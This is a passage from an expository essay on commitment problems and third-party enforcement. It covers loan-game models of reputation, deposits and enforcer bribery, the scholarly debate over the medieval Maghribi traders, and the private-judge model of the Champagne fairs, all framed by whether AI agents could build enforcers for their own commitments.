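# Can AI agents create third-party enforcers that make their commitments credible?

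## The commitment problem and what an outside enforcer adds

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both benefit from a deal, but one would later gain by breaking its promise. The other knows this, so the deal fails. The problem occurs in lending, long-distance trade and peace settlements between states. The parties lack a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep.

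One old remedy is a third-party enforcer, someone or something outside the deal that records, judges or punishes breaches of it. Economists call this public-order enforcement when it is done by the courts and officials of a ruler, city, church or state. Merchants' associations, hired arbitrators and mafias have supplied private-order enforcement, which does not rest on a state's coercive power. It is an open question whether AI agents (software systems that plan and act on somebody's behalf) could build such an enforcer for themselves, and much of the evidence comes from cases in which people built one.

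### A loan of 100

Suppose A can lend B 100, which B can trade with and turn into 150. B can then return 120, leaving A with a gain of 20 and himself with 30, or he can keep all 150. If the two meet only once and nobody else is watching, B does better by keeping everything. A can work this out beforehand, so she does not lend, and they miss the gain of 50 they could have shared. B's promise to repay doesn't help, because he would make the same promise if he planned to keep the money.

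B's freedom to cheat hurts him here, and he would gladly give it up if he could do so in a way that A believed. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) illustrates this with a legal privilege of corporations, the "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that nobody can sue has trouble borrowing. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go. The kidnapper and the prisoner both want the release, but they may search desperately for a way to bind the prisoner to silence and not find one.

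Now let the loan recur. How B behaves depends on his discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next round's payoff is worth today. With δ = 0.9, a payment of 30 next round counts as 27 now, and 30 in the round after that counts as 24.3. If B always repays, he earns

30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30/(1−δ).

If B cheats, he gets 150 once and A never lends to him again. He does at least as well by always repaying if 30/(1−δ) ≥ 150, or δ ≥ 0.8. At δ = 0.9, always repaying is worth 300, so he repays. At δ = 0.7, it is worth only 100, so he cheats.

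δ depends on how likely B is to stay in the market as well as on B's patience. *On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit 2001) multiplies the ordinary discount factor by the chance that a trader survives to the next period. If B has a discount factor of 0.95 but a one-in-five chance of leaving the market each round, B's effective δ is 0.76, and B cheats. A known final round is worse, because then A never lends at all. B would keep the money in the final round, so A will not lend in it. B then has no future loan to lose by cheating in the round before, so A will not lend in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

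### When lenders share news

So far, B loses only A's future business if he cheats her. This is called bilateral reputation, and it works when the same two people meet often. Suppose instead that ten lenders take turns, so that B sees A only every tenth round. With δ = 0.9, B gains 120 today by cheating her (150 instead of 30) and gives up 30 in ten rounds, 30 in twenty, and so on. Those losses are worth about 16 today. B would do better by being honest only if δ were at least about 0.98.

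Under multilateral reputation, a cheater loses future business with a whole group, including people he never cheated. If all ten lenders refuse B after one default, he loses 30 in every later round. At δ = 0.9 that loss is worth 270, far more than the 120 he gains by defaulting, and the required δ falls back to 0.8.

The arrangement works only if other lenders are likely enough to hear of a default. If they all hear of it with probability *p*, and otherwise none of them does, B compares a gain of 120 from defaulting with an expected loss of 270*p*, so *p* must be at least about 0.44. The lenders must also be willing to turn B away, even though each gives up a profit of 20 by doing so and B can offer any one of them better terms to lend. Dixit (2009), in *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity*, describes this weakness in traders' boycotts of a predatory ruler, who can buy off single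 traders with special deals. The group then needs a penal code that punishes members who break the boycott, members who fail to punish them, and so on.

Growth makes both conditions harder to meet. *Economic Governance 2*, a set of lecture slides (Dixit 2007), presents a model in which traders sit around a circle, meet their neighbours more often than distant people, and hear less of what happens far away. In a small circle, everyone deals honestly with everyone else. Past a critical size, for plausible values, the distance over which traders are honest shrinks as the circle grows, because people who would once have heard about a fraud may now miss it. Medium-sized groups do worst because they are too large to govern themselves by gossip and too small to pay for outside governance.

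### What an outsider can do

The simplest service an outside enforcer can provide is to keep a record of defaults. If other lenders hear of a default only one time in five (*p* = 0.2), B cheats. An outsider who lists every default and answers any lender who asks brings *p* close to 1, and B then repays even though the outsider does nothing to him directly.

But if anybody can add a name to the list, people can use it for blackmail. B may insist that he did repay, or that the goods he received in exchange were rotten, so someone has to decide whose account to believe. An arbitrator is a third party that decides who broke an agreement, whether or not it can punish them. Even a careful arbitrator can't tell whether some promises were kept. Schelling proposed basing the agreement on something people can observe, as when an employer pays a salesman by his sales because nobody can measure his effort.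 The same party can both keep the records and judge disputes, as a private judge does in a well-known model of the medieval fairs of Champagne.

An outsider can also hold a deposit. If B hands over 120 and forfeits it on default, cheating leaves him with 150 − 120 = 30, no more than honesty does, and the loan becomes possible even in a single round. But people who need to borrow 100 rarely have 120 to spare. Repeated lending reduces the deposit needed. At δ = 0.7, honesty is worth 100 to B and cheating 150, so a deposit of 50 removes the gain from cheating. The outsider may hold the payment instead. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a scheme for AI agents in which a program can keep a client's money until the agent proves that it has done the agreed work.

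Punishment works like a deposit but doesn't tie up money beforehand. A penalty as bad for B as losing 120 is enough if he is sure to suffer it, but the penalty must be 240 if the enforcer catches him only half the time. Punishment does not deter someone with no assets and nothing else to lose, which is why Schelling listed the contractor who cannot pay damages among those who may be unable to make a bargain.

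### Who enforces the enforcer

Each of these services gives the outsider something to sell. In a bargaining example from Schelling, a buyer wants to convince a seller that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house, so he makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he goes higher. The seller can then find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet called off, so the commitment has only moved the negotiation to someone else.

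A second enforcer could watch the first, but then the second needs watching too. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Leonid Hurwicz (2007) traced this regress to the Roman poet Juvenal and argued that there are several ways to end it. Devices can enforce some rules without a human guard, such as those that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest by character. Voters can throw out a supervisor who tolerates corruption. Three guards can also watch each other in a circle, but this works only if being watched keeps a guard honest, and the three can instead collude and split a bribe. States face the same problem because, as Dixit notes, the people who carry out a court's orders choose whether to do so.

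The simplest answer is to turn the logic of the loan on the enforcer itself. Let it earn a fee F in each round for as long as people trust it, and let someone offer it a one-off bribe *b*. If it takes the bribe it keeps this round's fee but loses every later one. It therefore refuses if

δF/(1−δ) ≥ *b*.

With F = 10 and δ = 0.9, the future fees are worth 90, and the enforcer withstands bribes up to 90.

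In the loan game that is not enough. B gains 120 if he can cheat A and stay in good standing, so he can offer the enforcer a bribe of 100 and still come out ahead. The enforcer must earn at least 13.3 per round to have no reason to take any bribe B would offer. But if B alone pays the fee, and the enforcer can only punish him by reporting him, a fee above about 16.7 leaves him so little honest profit that he would rather cheat and leave the market. Dixit derives the general rule that the fee must be high enough to keep the enforcer honest and low enough to keep its customers honest. At δ = 0.8, where A and B could only just keep their loans honest without an enforcer, no such fee exists.

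Having more customers makes an enforcer harder for one borrower to bribe, but many borrowers bribing it at once may still succeed. An enforcer that serves ten such pairs at 10 each stands to lose 900, which is more than any single borrower can offer. Ten borrowers who offer bribes in the same round can offer up to 1,200 between them. The inequality also assumes that customers always find out about a bribe. If they find out only half the time, an enforcer that could resist bribes of up to 90 can resist only those up to 45.

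### Enforcers for profit

Dixit's *Lawlessness and Economics* examines the private arrangements people use where the state is weak, including enforcement as a business. Its model of that business starts from a story that a Sicilian cattle breeder told the sociologist Diego Gambetta. The breeder wants to sell a poor animal as a good one, the butcher wants to avoid paying, and each knows the other's intention. So both pay a man called Peppe a percentage of the deal. Peppe took 2 percent when he only supplied information, and more when he also guaranteed quality and payment.

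Dixit separates these two trades because they go wrong in different ways. A Peppe who sells information can extort a customer by threatening to tell everyone that the customer is a cheat unless he pays extra. Dixit finds that fear of losing the customer restrains Peppe if the service costs him little and the effective discount factor, which includes both men's odds of survival, is above one half. Peppe can also double-cross a customer by taking money from the other side to hide its record. This is harder to prevent, because some people cheat whatever happens, and a victim cannot tell whether Peppe was corrupt or the cheating was just bad luck. In the model, customers must sometimes stop using a Peppe who has done nothing wrong, or he would have no reason to stay honest.

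If Peppe punishes cheats, he has no records to falsify, but he is more tempted to double-cross a customer because letting a cheat go also saves him the trouble and danger of punishing the cheat. He can also charge more than the whole benefit he brings, because once everyone else has his protection, a trader who refuses to pay must stop trading altogether. Dixit calls such an enforcer a "parasite", which the group can get rid of only by acting together.

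He also finds that where enforcement is very profitable, rivals fight to become the enforcer, and the winner cannot expect to keep the position for long. Suppose the enforcer with F = 10 and δ = 0.9 has a one in three chance of losing its place each round. Its effective δ drops to 0.6, and it now sells out for any payment above 15. Private enforcement may therefore fail where people need it most.

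### Why AI agents may need enforcers

Formal governance has often been "too slow to be effective" even for human trade, as Dixit puts it, and software can make and break a deal in seconds. Reputation also works poorly if a cheater can change its name. If B can take a new name after each default, and lenders trust newcomers, he cheats in every round unless the new name costs at least 120. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) applies this reasoning to markets of AI agents. Registries where agents can rate each other went live in January 2026 on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread manipulation of the ratings through fake identities, and *AgentValve* (2026) gives a median fee of 5.5 cents for posting a reputation record there. Copying raises a problem that human lenders never faced, because someone has to set the rules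 for whether a copy of B owes A anything. Under one of the three sets of rules that *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) compares, a copy takes on its source's standing commitment but not its source's money or later history. Some dealings may also be beyond the reach of any state. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe agents that run on public infrastructure with no central governing authority, and Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers a future with several powerful AI systems and no outside law strong enough to bind them all. Unless such systems can bind themselves directly through software, they would have to find or build an enforcer.

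### Four questions to ask of any enforcer

A medieval judge and a computer program have little in common, but the same four questions apply to both.

1. What does the enforcer know? It may see the breach itself, or only hear two parties' accounts of it.
2. What can it do to a cheater? The loan game gives the yardstick: the cheater must expect to lose at least the 120 that he gains.
3. Why would it stay honest? Future fees are one reason, and the size of the likely bribe matters as much as the size of the fee. The danger is capture, in which an enforcer comes to serve one party, its own members or itself instead of applying the agreed rules.
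4. Whom does it leave out or harm? An enforcer can keep every promise to its customers and still do damage. *From Wild West to the Godfather*, a study of markets for protection, finds that guarding some property deflects thieves onto the property of people who cannot pay, and that a mafia has reason to prey on the unprotected itself, because that raises demand for its services.

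## The Maghribi traders and enforcement by reputation

The best-known case of enforcement by reputation is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in the Muslim lands west of Egypt. In the eleventh century, they shipped flax, olive oil, copper and textiles between Mediterranean ports from Spain to Constantinople. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Old Cairo, could avoid a long voyage by having a fellow trader in Palermo sell his goods. But the trader in Palermo could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the owner would struggle to find out.

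In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that courts were of little use against a dishonest agent overseas. Agents stayed honest, he wrote, because a man who cheated one Maghribi trader lost the business of the others, an arrangement he called a coalition. The World Bank opened a 2002 report on market institutions with this example, and economists often cite it as evidence that complex trade can grow without state courts. The Cambridge economists Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie replied in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008) that no such coalition existed.

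### Letters and favours

Almost everything historians know about these traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom attached to a synagogue in Fustat. People left old papers there that might bear the name of God, including business letters, accounts and court records as well as religious texts. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about known traders, mostly letters between merchants and agents.

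Agents mostly worked for favours rather than wages. *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein, 2019) describes the usual agreement, called a *suhba* or formal friendship, in which one trader did a job for another, who then owed him a service of equal value. A minor trader might spend two weeks gathering flax for an important one, who could repay him in full with a short letter of introduction. Neither could sue the other for idle or careless work. About three quarters of agency relations took this form, according to a count by the historian Jessica Goldberg cited in *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012). Traders could have used paid agents under contracts that gave them more protection in court, but they usually chose not to.

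### Why a merchant shuns someone else's cheat

In 1993 Greif turned his argument into a formal model, and some round numbers show how it works. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 100 and has a discount factor of 0.9. In each round there is a one-in-five chance that he and his merchant part for reasons unrelated to his honesty, such as a bankruptcy. Suppose too that nobody hires a known cheat, and that an honest agent who loses his merchant finds another at once. If the agent steals, he gets 100 and never works again. If he stays honest, he earns his wage W in every round, which is worth

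W/(1 − 0.9) = 10W.

A wage of 10 is therefore enough to keep him honest.

Now another merchant, whom nobody has cheated, considers hiring a man who once stole from somebody else. The cheat knows that nobody else will take him on, so his income will stop for good when he and this merchant part. Staying honest is worth less to him:

W/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 3.6W.

The merchant would have to pay the cheat 28 a round to outweigh the 100 he could steal. He can hire an agent with a clean record for 10, so he turns the cheat away to save 18 a round rather than out of loyalty to the victim. The cheat can't get hired by offering to work for 10, because at that wage he would steal again.

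All agents in Greif's model are equally prone to cheat, so a past theft is no sign of bad character. A known cheat costs more to keep honest only because he has less to lose. This higher wage removes a difficulty that Dixit found in traders' boycotts, where the group had to punish members who broke ranks. In Greif's model, nobody has to punish a merchant who hires a cheat, because the merchant already bears the cost of the higher wage.

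But the result depends on what merchants expect of each other. If they expect others to hire a cheat as readily as an honest man, both kinds of agent have the same amount to lose and need the same wage to stay honest, so merchants who were never cheated have no reason to shun anyone. That wage is much higher, at 64 if an agent without a post has an even chance of finding one each round, and the full 100 if he finds one immediately, because he then loses nothing by cheating. Whichever expectation merchants share, each has reason to act as the others expect.

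Greif uses culture to explain why different groups settled on different expectations. He argues that the Maghribis drew on Jewish and Muslim ideas of shared responsibility for wrongdoing, while the merchants of Genoa had a more individualistic culture, left punishment to the victim and so came to rely on courts. Edwards and Ogilvie find no evidence that the Maghribis held more collectivist beliefs than anybody else.

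Greif's model also gives merchants a reason to hire from within the group. An outsider can't expect work from the other members, so he too has less to lose by cheating and must be paid more to stay honest. An agent who trades on his own account is safer to hire, because if he cheats, other traders can keep the goods they hold for him and the money they owe him. In the 1989 version of the model, agents could even cheat a known cheat without harming their own reputations.

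The wage is a problem for the model because most agents did not receive one. Bernstein asks how a merchant could pay extra for honesty when the two sides exchanged services of equal value. Greif suggested to her that the extra might take the form of better service, but she points out that this would increase what the agent owed in return. Harbord's *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (2006) reworks the model so that traders serve each other without pay, which seems a better fit. An agent only needs to expect benefits from staying in the group that exceed what he could steal, and those benefits can be future favours instead of money.

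### The case against a coalition

Edwards and Ogilvie's 2008 paper begins with the courts, where the traders registered partnerships, certified accounts and pursued debts. They could turn to Jewish courts, Muslim judges and sometimes the sultan. Gil concluded that, with some exceptions, their business associations rested on a deed drawn up by a court. S. D. Goitein, the other leading scholar of the Geniza, gave friendship a larger role but observed that business friends usually had one or more formal partnerships as well. Gil's conclusion is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's count of unpaid agency. The two scholars may be describing different relationships, since a friendship could last a lifetime while a partnership covered a single venture.

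The traders also worked with outsiders. One flax merchant, Ibn 'Awkal, had what a historian called "a whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents". Traders gave overland shipments to Muslim friends because Jews could not travel on the Sabbath. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that nobody could have trusted a Muslim with goods if exclusion by fellow Maghribis had been the only thing that kept agents honest. Greif replies that his theory allows for some outside agents, whom a merchant would use when the extra profit covered the extra cost.

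Slow news is a more serious difficulty. Edwards and Ogilvie estimate that word of a fraud would have taken many months, possibly years, to reach every trader. They mention two brothers in Algeria who wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. In the loan game, a long enough delay makes cheating more profitable than repaying. At δ = 0.9, honesty was worth 300 to the borrower. If news of a default reaches other lenders one round late, he can default on a second lender before it arrives, but he collects only 285 in today's terms, so he does better by repaying. If the news arrives two rounds late, he cheats, because he can default three times and collect about 406.

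Greif answers that not every trader has to hear of every fraud. A merchant only needs the means and a reason to find out about an agent before hiring him. In the loan game, a default had to become known only about 44 percent of the time, which supports his answer. Mediterranean trade was also slow, and merchants carried letters as well as goods. But the news had to arrive before the cheat was next hired, and no surviving count shows how often it did.

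News could also be false. Greif wrote that merchants shunned a cheat until he compensated his victim, and Edwards and Ogilvie object that this gives people a reason to invent a grievance. Traders did not believe everything they heard. Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo, who was tired of one of his partners, told him he would never have joined him "had I listened to what people say".

### How both sides changed their argument

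Greif's page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* lists three positions that his critics have held. In 2008 they called the legal system the traders' main way of enforcing contracts. In the 2009 version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie put the courts alongside reputation and repeated dealings between the same two parties. By the 2012 journal article, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they held that the evidence was too thin to settle how much the courts mattered, and that traders used them as a last resort. They also accepted that some traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts but was not exclusive and had no clear membership.

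Greif complains that his critics accused him in 2008 of misrepresenting the documents, then argued in 2012 that the documents themselves gave a false picture of reality. He is right that they weakened their claims about the courts. But they denied throughout that the coalition existed, and even in the 2008 paper they accepted that the traders sometimes used "some degree of collective punishment".

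Greif also softened his position. In 1989 he defined the coalition by an implicit contract under which each merchant would employ only members. In 2012 he treated the traders' preference for each other as a prediction of his theory rather than a condition for it. This is easier to defend, and it brings him so close to the web of associates that he calls his critics' reading "not different at all" from his own. He and his critics still disagree about how far punishment spread beyond the people directly involved and how much enforcement depended on the courts.

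### Abūn ben Sadaqa

In 1055 Abūn ben Sadaqa wrote from Jerusalem to a correspondent named Hayyim, complaining that people were ruining him by bringing up, in every conversation, the money he had taken from "the Maghribi gentleman". Hayyim was ashamed to receive Abūn's letters, and Nahray ben Nissim, the leading Maghribi merchant in Fustat, had stopped answering them. Greif wrote in 1989 that Abūn had been accused, though not in court, of embezzling from another trader, and that merchants as far away as Sicily had ended agency relations with him.

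Edwards and Ogilvie find much less in the letter. Abūn does not say that the missing money came from trade, and he mentions the authorities and officials in charge of inheritances. He curses whoever passed on what he had heard "in the court of the Head", which they take to mean that the accusation was already before a court of law. The letter mentions nobody in Sicily. Hayyim's family name linked him to Palermo, but he was in Alexandria, 315 miles from Jerusalem, and was still writing to Abūn. Nahray was doing business with Abūn again within four years.

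Greif's strongest reply is that Gil mistranslated *majlis* as "court", in the sense of a law court, when the word could mean any hall where people gathered. Greif thinks Abūn feared trouble with the authorities but was not yet in any. His claim about Sicily is only an inference. Hayyim had brothers there, and Greif finds it hard to believe that Hayyim did not tell them.

Greif also cites Gil's view that the money belonged to a Sicilian trader who had died in Jerusalem, and he adds in a footnote that this trader was Hayyim's father. If this is right, the victim was a merchant, which helps Greif's case. But Hayyim and his brothers were then the victim's sons, so their coldness towards Abūn is not evidence of how uninvolved merchants behaved. The remaining evidence is Nahray's silence, the talk in Jerusalem, and another letter in which Abūn complained that nobody "in these lands" would go into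 business with him. This suggests that people he had not harmed punished him, but not that traders across the Mediterranean boycotted him.

Goldberg concluded that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. If so, the punishment continued after he was cleared of the charge. Bernstein quotes the same letter to show how the rumour grew. People first said that Abūn owed the authorities a hundred gold coins, then five hundred, then a thousand. She calls this effect "echo", and merchants of the time knew to be wary of it.

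### Yaḥyā ben Mūsā

Around 1040, Ya'qūb ibn 'Allān, a merchant in Fustat, accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, from al-Mahdiyya in Tunisia, of holding back money from a sale. Yaḥyā wrote to his partner in Egypt that people then turned hostile and that those who owed money to his late father "conspired to keep it from me". Greif interprets this as merchants who had no part in the quarrel punishing an accused agent by withholding payment.

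Edwards and Ogilvie point out that the trouble began only when a power of attorney arrived from Egypt. A local judge validated it and then, in Yaḥyā's words, "stopped the affair". Ya'qūb meanwhile appealed to the rabbinical court in Fustat. He had already asked it to send its findings to the court of the Nagid, the head of North Africa's Jews, some 1,300 miles away. Greif left all this out in 1989. He also changed the quotation, using square brackets to mark the change, so that the debtors owed money to Yaḥyā and not to his father. He defends the change by arguing that Yaḥyā was liable for his father's obligations.

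His better argument is that the court had not got Ya'qūb his money. Ya'qūb complained that he had appealed "various times" without reforming Yaḥyā. He warned that he might have to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about Yaḥyā's conduct, above all in Jerusalem, where most communities had representatives. He also spoke of going to non-Jewish judges. Yaḥyā promised to honour any judgment but wrote that he wanted only to be cleared. The Nagid reassured Yaḥyā that Ya'qūb had made such claims before and that people remembered it.

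The letter describes court and reputation working together, though each side treats the case as a choice between them. Traders began holding back the money because of a legal document from Egypt, and stopped because of a judge whose word they accepted. A court that could not force a man in Tunisia to pay could still tell his neighbours whether to believe the accusation. The judge's role was similar to that of the record-keeper in the loan game. Greif accepts that courts had such a role, writing that they made misconduct public and helped to define it.

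### What the counts can show

In Greif's sample, two percent of agents were Muslims. He also checked the examples that Edwards and Ogilvie gave of Muslim agents and partners, and found six people, or ten at most, among at least 550 associates of Maghribi traders, which is 1.1 to 1.8 percent. This estimate is a minimum because it counts only the Muslims whom Edwards and Ogilvie cited. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18.3 percent of the value that went abroad through agents. The gap would remain even if the Maghribi estimate missed many Muslims, and it fits the prediction that outsiders cost more to hire. Shared language, family and worship would also lead traders to choose agents from their own community.

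Greif also reports that 71 percent of the Maghribis who appear repeatedly in his data acted as both merchant and agent, against 21 percent of traders in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. His theory predicts this, because a merchant's own goods serve as a pledge of his honesty as an agent. But the figure is good evidence only of reciprocity and weak evidence of a coalition, since traders who exchange services will act in both roles whatever keeps them honest. The practice was also not unique to the Maghribis. According to *Historical Agency*, a review in the Jewish Review of Books of Mark Cohen's book on merchant custom and Jewish law, both Muslim and Jewish sources indicate that such exchanges were central to the economy of the medieval Islamic world.

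About 15 percent of the letters' content, again by Goldberg's count, concerned other traders' behaviour. Only reports of transactions took up more space. Greif contrasts this with thousands of letters from a sixteenth-century Genoese family, in which a historian found none that shared details of a deal with anyone outside the deal. The comparison spans five hundred years and relies on one family's archive for the Genoese side. Still, the 15 percent figure shows that the Maghribi traders had a way to learn about each other, though it doesn't show how they acted on what they learned.

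In *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, Greif (2008) examined 745 documents in Gil's main collection and found 29 court documents. Three of these reflected disputes over agency, and three more may have. Thirteen concerned the estates of dead traders, where the law required a court. These counts undercut the 2008 claim that the traders made widespread, voluntary use of the law against agents. As Greif concedes, though, there would be few lawsuits if the courts were useless, but also if they were so effective that nobody dared to cheat. Similarly, the letters would contain no trace of boycotts if the threat of one always worked.

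According to Greif, Jewish courts awarded no damages, charged no interest on late payments and had trouble with agents who moved away. In one case, a trader in Alexandria had waited since about 1075 for accounts from a partner who kept avoiding him. He took legal action in 1085, after hearing that the partner was in Fustat.

The historian Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman published 105 partnership documents that allow a fairer test because they all come from the same archive. About 35 concern long-distance trade, and at most three of those involve a trade dispute, none clearly between a merchant and his agent. Of the 70 on other business, 22 reveal a legal dispute. Traders who were willing to go to court over a local workshop seem to have rarely done so over an agent abroad. Some overseas disputes may have gone before judges in Tunisia or Sicily, whose papers would not have ended up in Fustat, but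 that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Whose letters survived

All these counts rest on papers that one congregation discarded in one room. Nobody deposited papers systematically, and no trader's full correspondence survives. Goitein estimated that Maghribis wrote at least 80 percent of the Geniza's business letters, so it contains little evidence about their rivals. Edwards and Ogilvie argue in their 2012 article that people had less reason to put records in Arabic script, which Muslim courts required, into a store for Hebrew writing. Lawsuits against agents may therefore have been common and left no trace. Letters to Muslim agents would be missing for the same reason, and Ibn 'Awkal had a scribe who could write them.

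Greif replies that many Arabic papers did survive, apparently because people emptied out their old documents without sorting them. Of 159 Arabic legal documents from the Geniza, at least 16 reflect economic ties between people of different faiths, and only one of those 16 concerns long-distance trade. Legal records are the largest group of documents in the Geniza, and Jews still took most civil cases to Jewish courts. His points make it less likely that records of many lawsuits are missing, but they don't rule it out.

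The comparison with Genoa is biased in the other direction. Much of what scholars know about the early Genoese comes from the registers of notaries, who recorded formal contracts and had no reason to record gossip, while the Geniza is mostly letters. Legal enforcement would therefore look more important in Genoa than in Fustat even if merchants in both places had behaved alike. Greif thinks the archives differ partly because people keep the papers they need. In his view, Genoa's tens of thousands of notarised agency contracts survive because contracts mattered there.

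### Later readings

Both sides quote Goldberg. Her 2005 dissertation analysed a random sample of about 900 documents and found that just over one percent of the text discussed legal action of any kind. She concluded then that traders relied on the merchant community more than on the law for much of their enforcement. In *Making Reputation Work* (2011), she accepted much of the criticism of Greif but still found that pressure from the business community helped to enforce agreements, though not in the way he proposed. In a 2012 article she called threats to reputation "a very minor plank" on top of market and legal institutions. Her book *Trade and Institutions in the Medieval Mediterranean* (2012) describes traders who used both gossip and the law, and she finds no evidence that they ever expelled an established merchant or had the power to do so.

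Ackerman-Lieberman also takes a position between the two camps. He agrees with Greif that reputation did much to preserve a trader's future opportunities, and that a merchant had no legal recourse against a formal friend who served him badly. But he finds that Jewish law shaped what the traders regarded as good conduct. They could hardly have agreed on who had cheated without a shared standard of this kind.

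Bernstein, a law professor at Chicago, explains how news of misconduct could have travelled without a coalition to carry it. In about 200 letters available in English, she found a small-world network. Traders in each town knew one another from the market and the synagogue, and a few large merchants linked the towns by letter. A trader in Fustat could therefore learn about a stranger in Palermo through a few intermediaries. The network needed no member list, and news did not have to reach everybody. Large merchants wrote to several people in each port and compared their reports, which made it risky for any of them to lie.

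The best evidence for her account is that agents seemed to cause more trouble where merchants could not check on them by letter. More than half of the transactions that traders described outside the postal routes led to a complaint about an agent or a report of loss. There is no comparable figure for trade along the routes, though, and remote places may have been riskier for other reasons.

The network she describes also differs from Greif's group of roughly equal, middling traders. Some merchants were much larger and better connected than the rest, and she doubts that any coalition could have shut them out. She thinks the deeds and witnesses, which Edwards and Ogilvie take as signs of reliance on courts, were equally useful to private enforcement, since a written record helps traders judge who is in the right. She shows that reputation could have supported the trade with little help from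 the law, but leaves open whether it did.

### Enforcement without an enforcer

Nobody now disputes that the traders used courts for some purposes, or that an agent's reputation mattered to people other than his current employer. There is strong evidence against a closed coalition that could expel its members, but Greif's argument no longer depends on one. He is more convincing on lawsuits against agents abroad, which look rare even by the fairest comparison available. The central claim of his model is that uninvolved merchants regularly refused to hire known cheats, and the direct evidence on this is a handful of letters that scholars can read either way.

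The traders had no third-party enforcer of the kind in the loan game, but the four questions still apply to them. They knew a good deal about each other through letters, witnesses and gossip, but they often could not tell whether a loss came from theft, a storm or a bad market. They could refuse a cheat future work and withhold money they already owed him, which mainly hurt men who meant to go on trading. One agent who ended up in court was more interested in alchemy than in trade. Greif notes that the few agents who ended up there seem to have cheated when the stakes were unusually high.

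There was no official to bribe, since each merchant judged for himself whom to hire, and in Greif's model he lost money if he judged badly. The weak point was false accusation, and the only check on it seems to have been that accusers had reputations too. Members also missed out on trade under this arrangement. The Maghribis thought business with the Christian world especially profitable, according to Greif, but they did not hire the Jewish merchants of Italy as agents.

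Nobody designed this arrangement, so the case offers little guidance on how parties who lack such ties could create an enforcer. The traders' families had married, prayed and done business together for generations before anyone needed to know whether Abūn was honest. Traders' identities were also harder to shed than an AI agent's name, because a trader who dropped his name would have lost the connections that made him worth hiring. Abūn signed his letter to Hayyim with the name of his birthplace in North Africa, apparently to remind Hayyim that Abūn was a Maghribi.

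## The Champagne fairs and the private judge

The Maghribi traders mostly hired men from their own community, yet they often could not tell who had cheated whom. Merchants at the fairs of Champagne, a county east of Paris, knew even less about each other. They came from Italy, Provence, Flanders, Germany and even Sweden. The fairs took place six times a year, moving between Troyes, Provins, Lagny and Bar-sur-Aube, and were the centre of European trade from about 1180 to the 1290s. Northern merchants sold cloth and wool there, and southern merchants sold spices and luxuries. Much of the business was on credit, so a buyer could be back in Genoa before his debt fell due.

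Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed that a private judge with no power to make buyers pay could still keep trade honest by recording unpaid awards and telling anyone who asked about them. Economists have cited this model ever since as evidence that long-distance trade can work without a state. The mathematics is sound, but historians who have looked for such a judge at the Champagne fairs have not found one.

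### A judge nobody has to obey

The model starts with a single trade, with payoffs measured in units of an honest trader's profit. If both sides deal honestly, each gets 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, each gets 0, the same as if they hadn't traded.

Milgrom and colleagues first prove that multilateral reputation could keep such trades honest if news of traders' past conduct were freely available, even if no two traders ever met twice. They then remove that news by imagining two endless lines of traders moving past each other in opposite directions. Each trader meets a stranger every round and knows only what has happened to himself. His conduct can't affect how later partners treat him, so everybody cheats every time, however patient they are.

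The judge's arrival gives each round six steps:

1. Before trading, each trader can ask the judge, at a cost Q, whether his partner has any unpaid awards against him.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim of cheating can appeal to the judge at a cost C, but only if he made the enquiry first.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay the victim an amount J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him. Paying costs him f(J), which may be more than J because he loses something in turning distant goods or land into money.
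6. The judge adds any unpaid award to his record.

Suppose every trader enquires before each deal, trades honestly if both sides have enquired and both records are clean, and otherwise refuses to trade. Victims appeal, and cheats pay what the judge awards. Nobody gains by departing from this pattern if, and only if,

(1−Q)δ/(1−δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α−1, f(C)].

The left-hand side is the value of a clean record. A trader in good standing makes 1 − Q in every later round, and with a discount factor of δ those profits are worth (1−Q)δ/(1−δ) today. A cheat would rather give up trading than pay an award that costs him more than this, which limits how large an award the judge can set.

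The right-hand side sets a minimum for the award. Cheating brings in α − 1 more than honesty does, so the award must cost the cheat at least that much. The award must also be at least as large as C, or the victim would not appeal and the judge would never learn of the fraud. This second requirement appears in the formula as f(J) ≥ f(C), so that every term is a cost to the payer.

A trader who skips the enquiry to save Q, relying on others to screen out the cheats, has no right of appeal. His partner knows this and cheats him. Traders also have their own reason to avoid anyone who has not paid an award against him, because such a person has already lost his future trade and so has no reason to deal honestly. The boycott therefore needs no penalties for traders who ignore it.

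### An example with no slack

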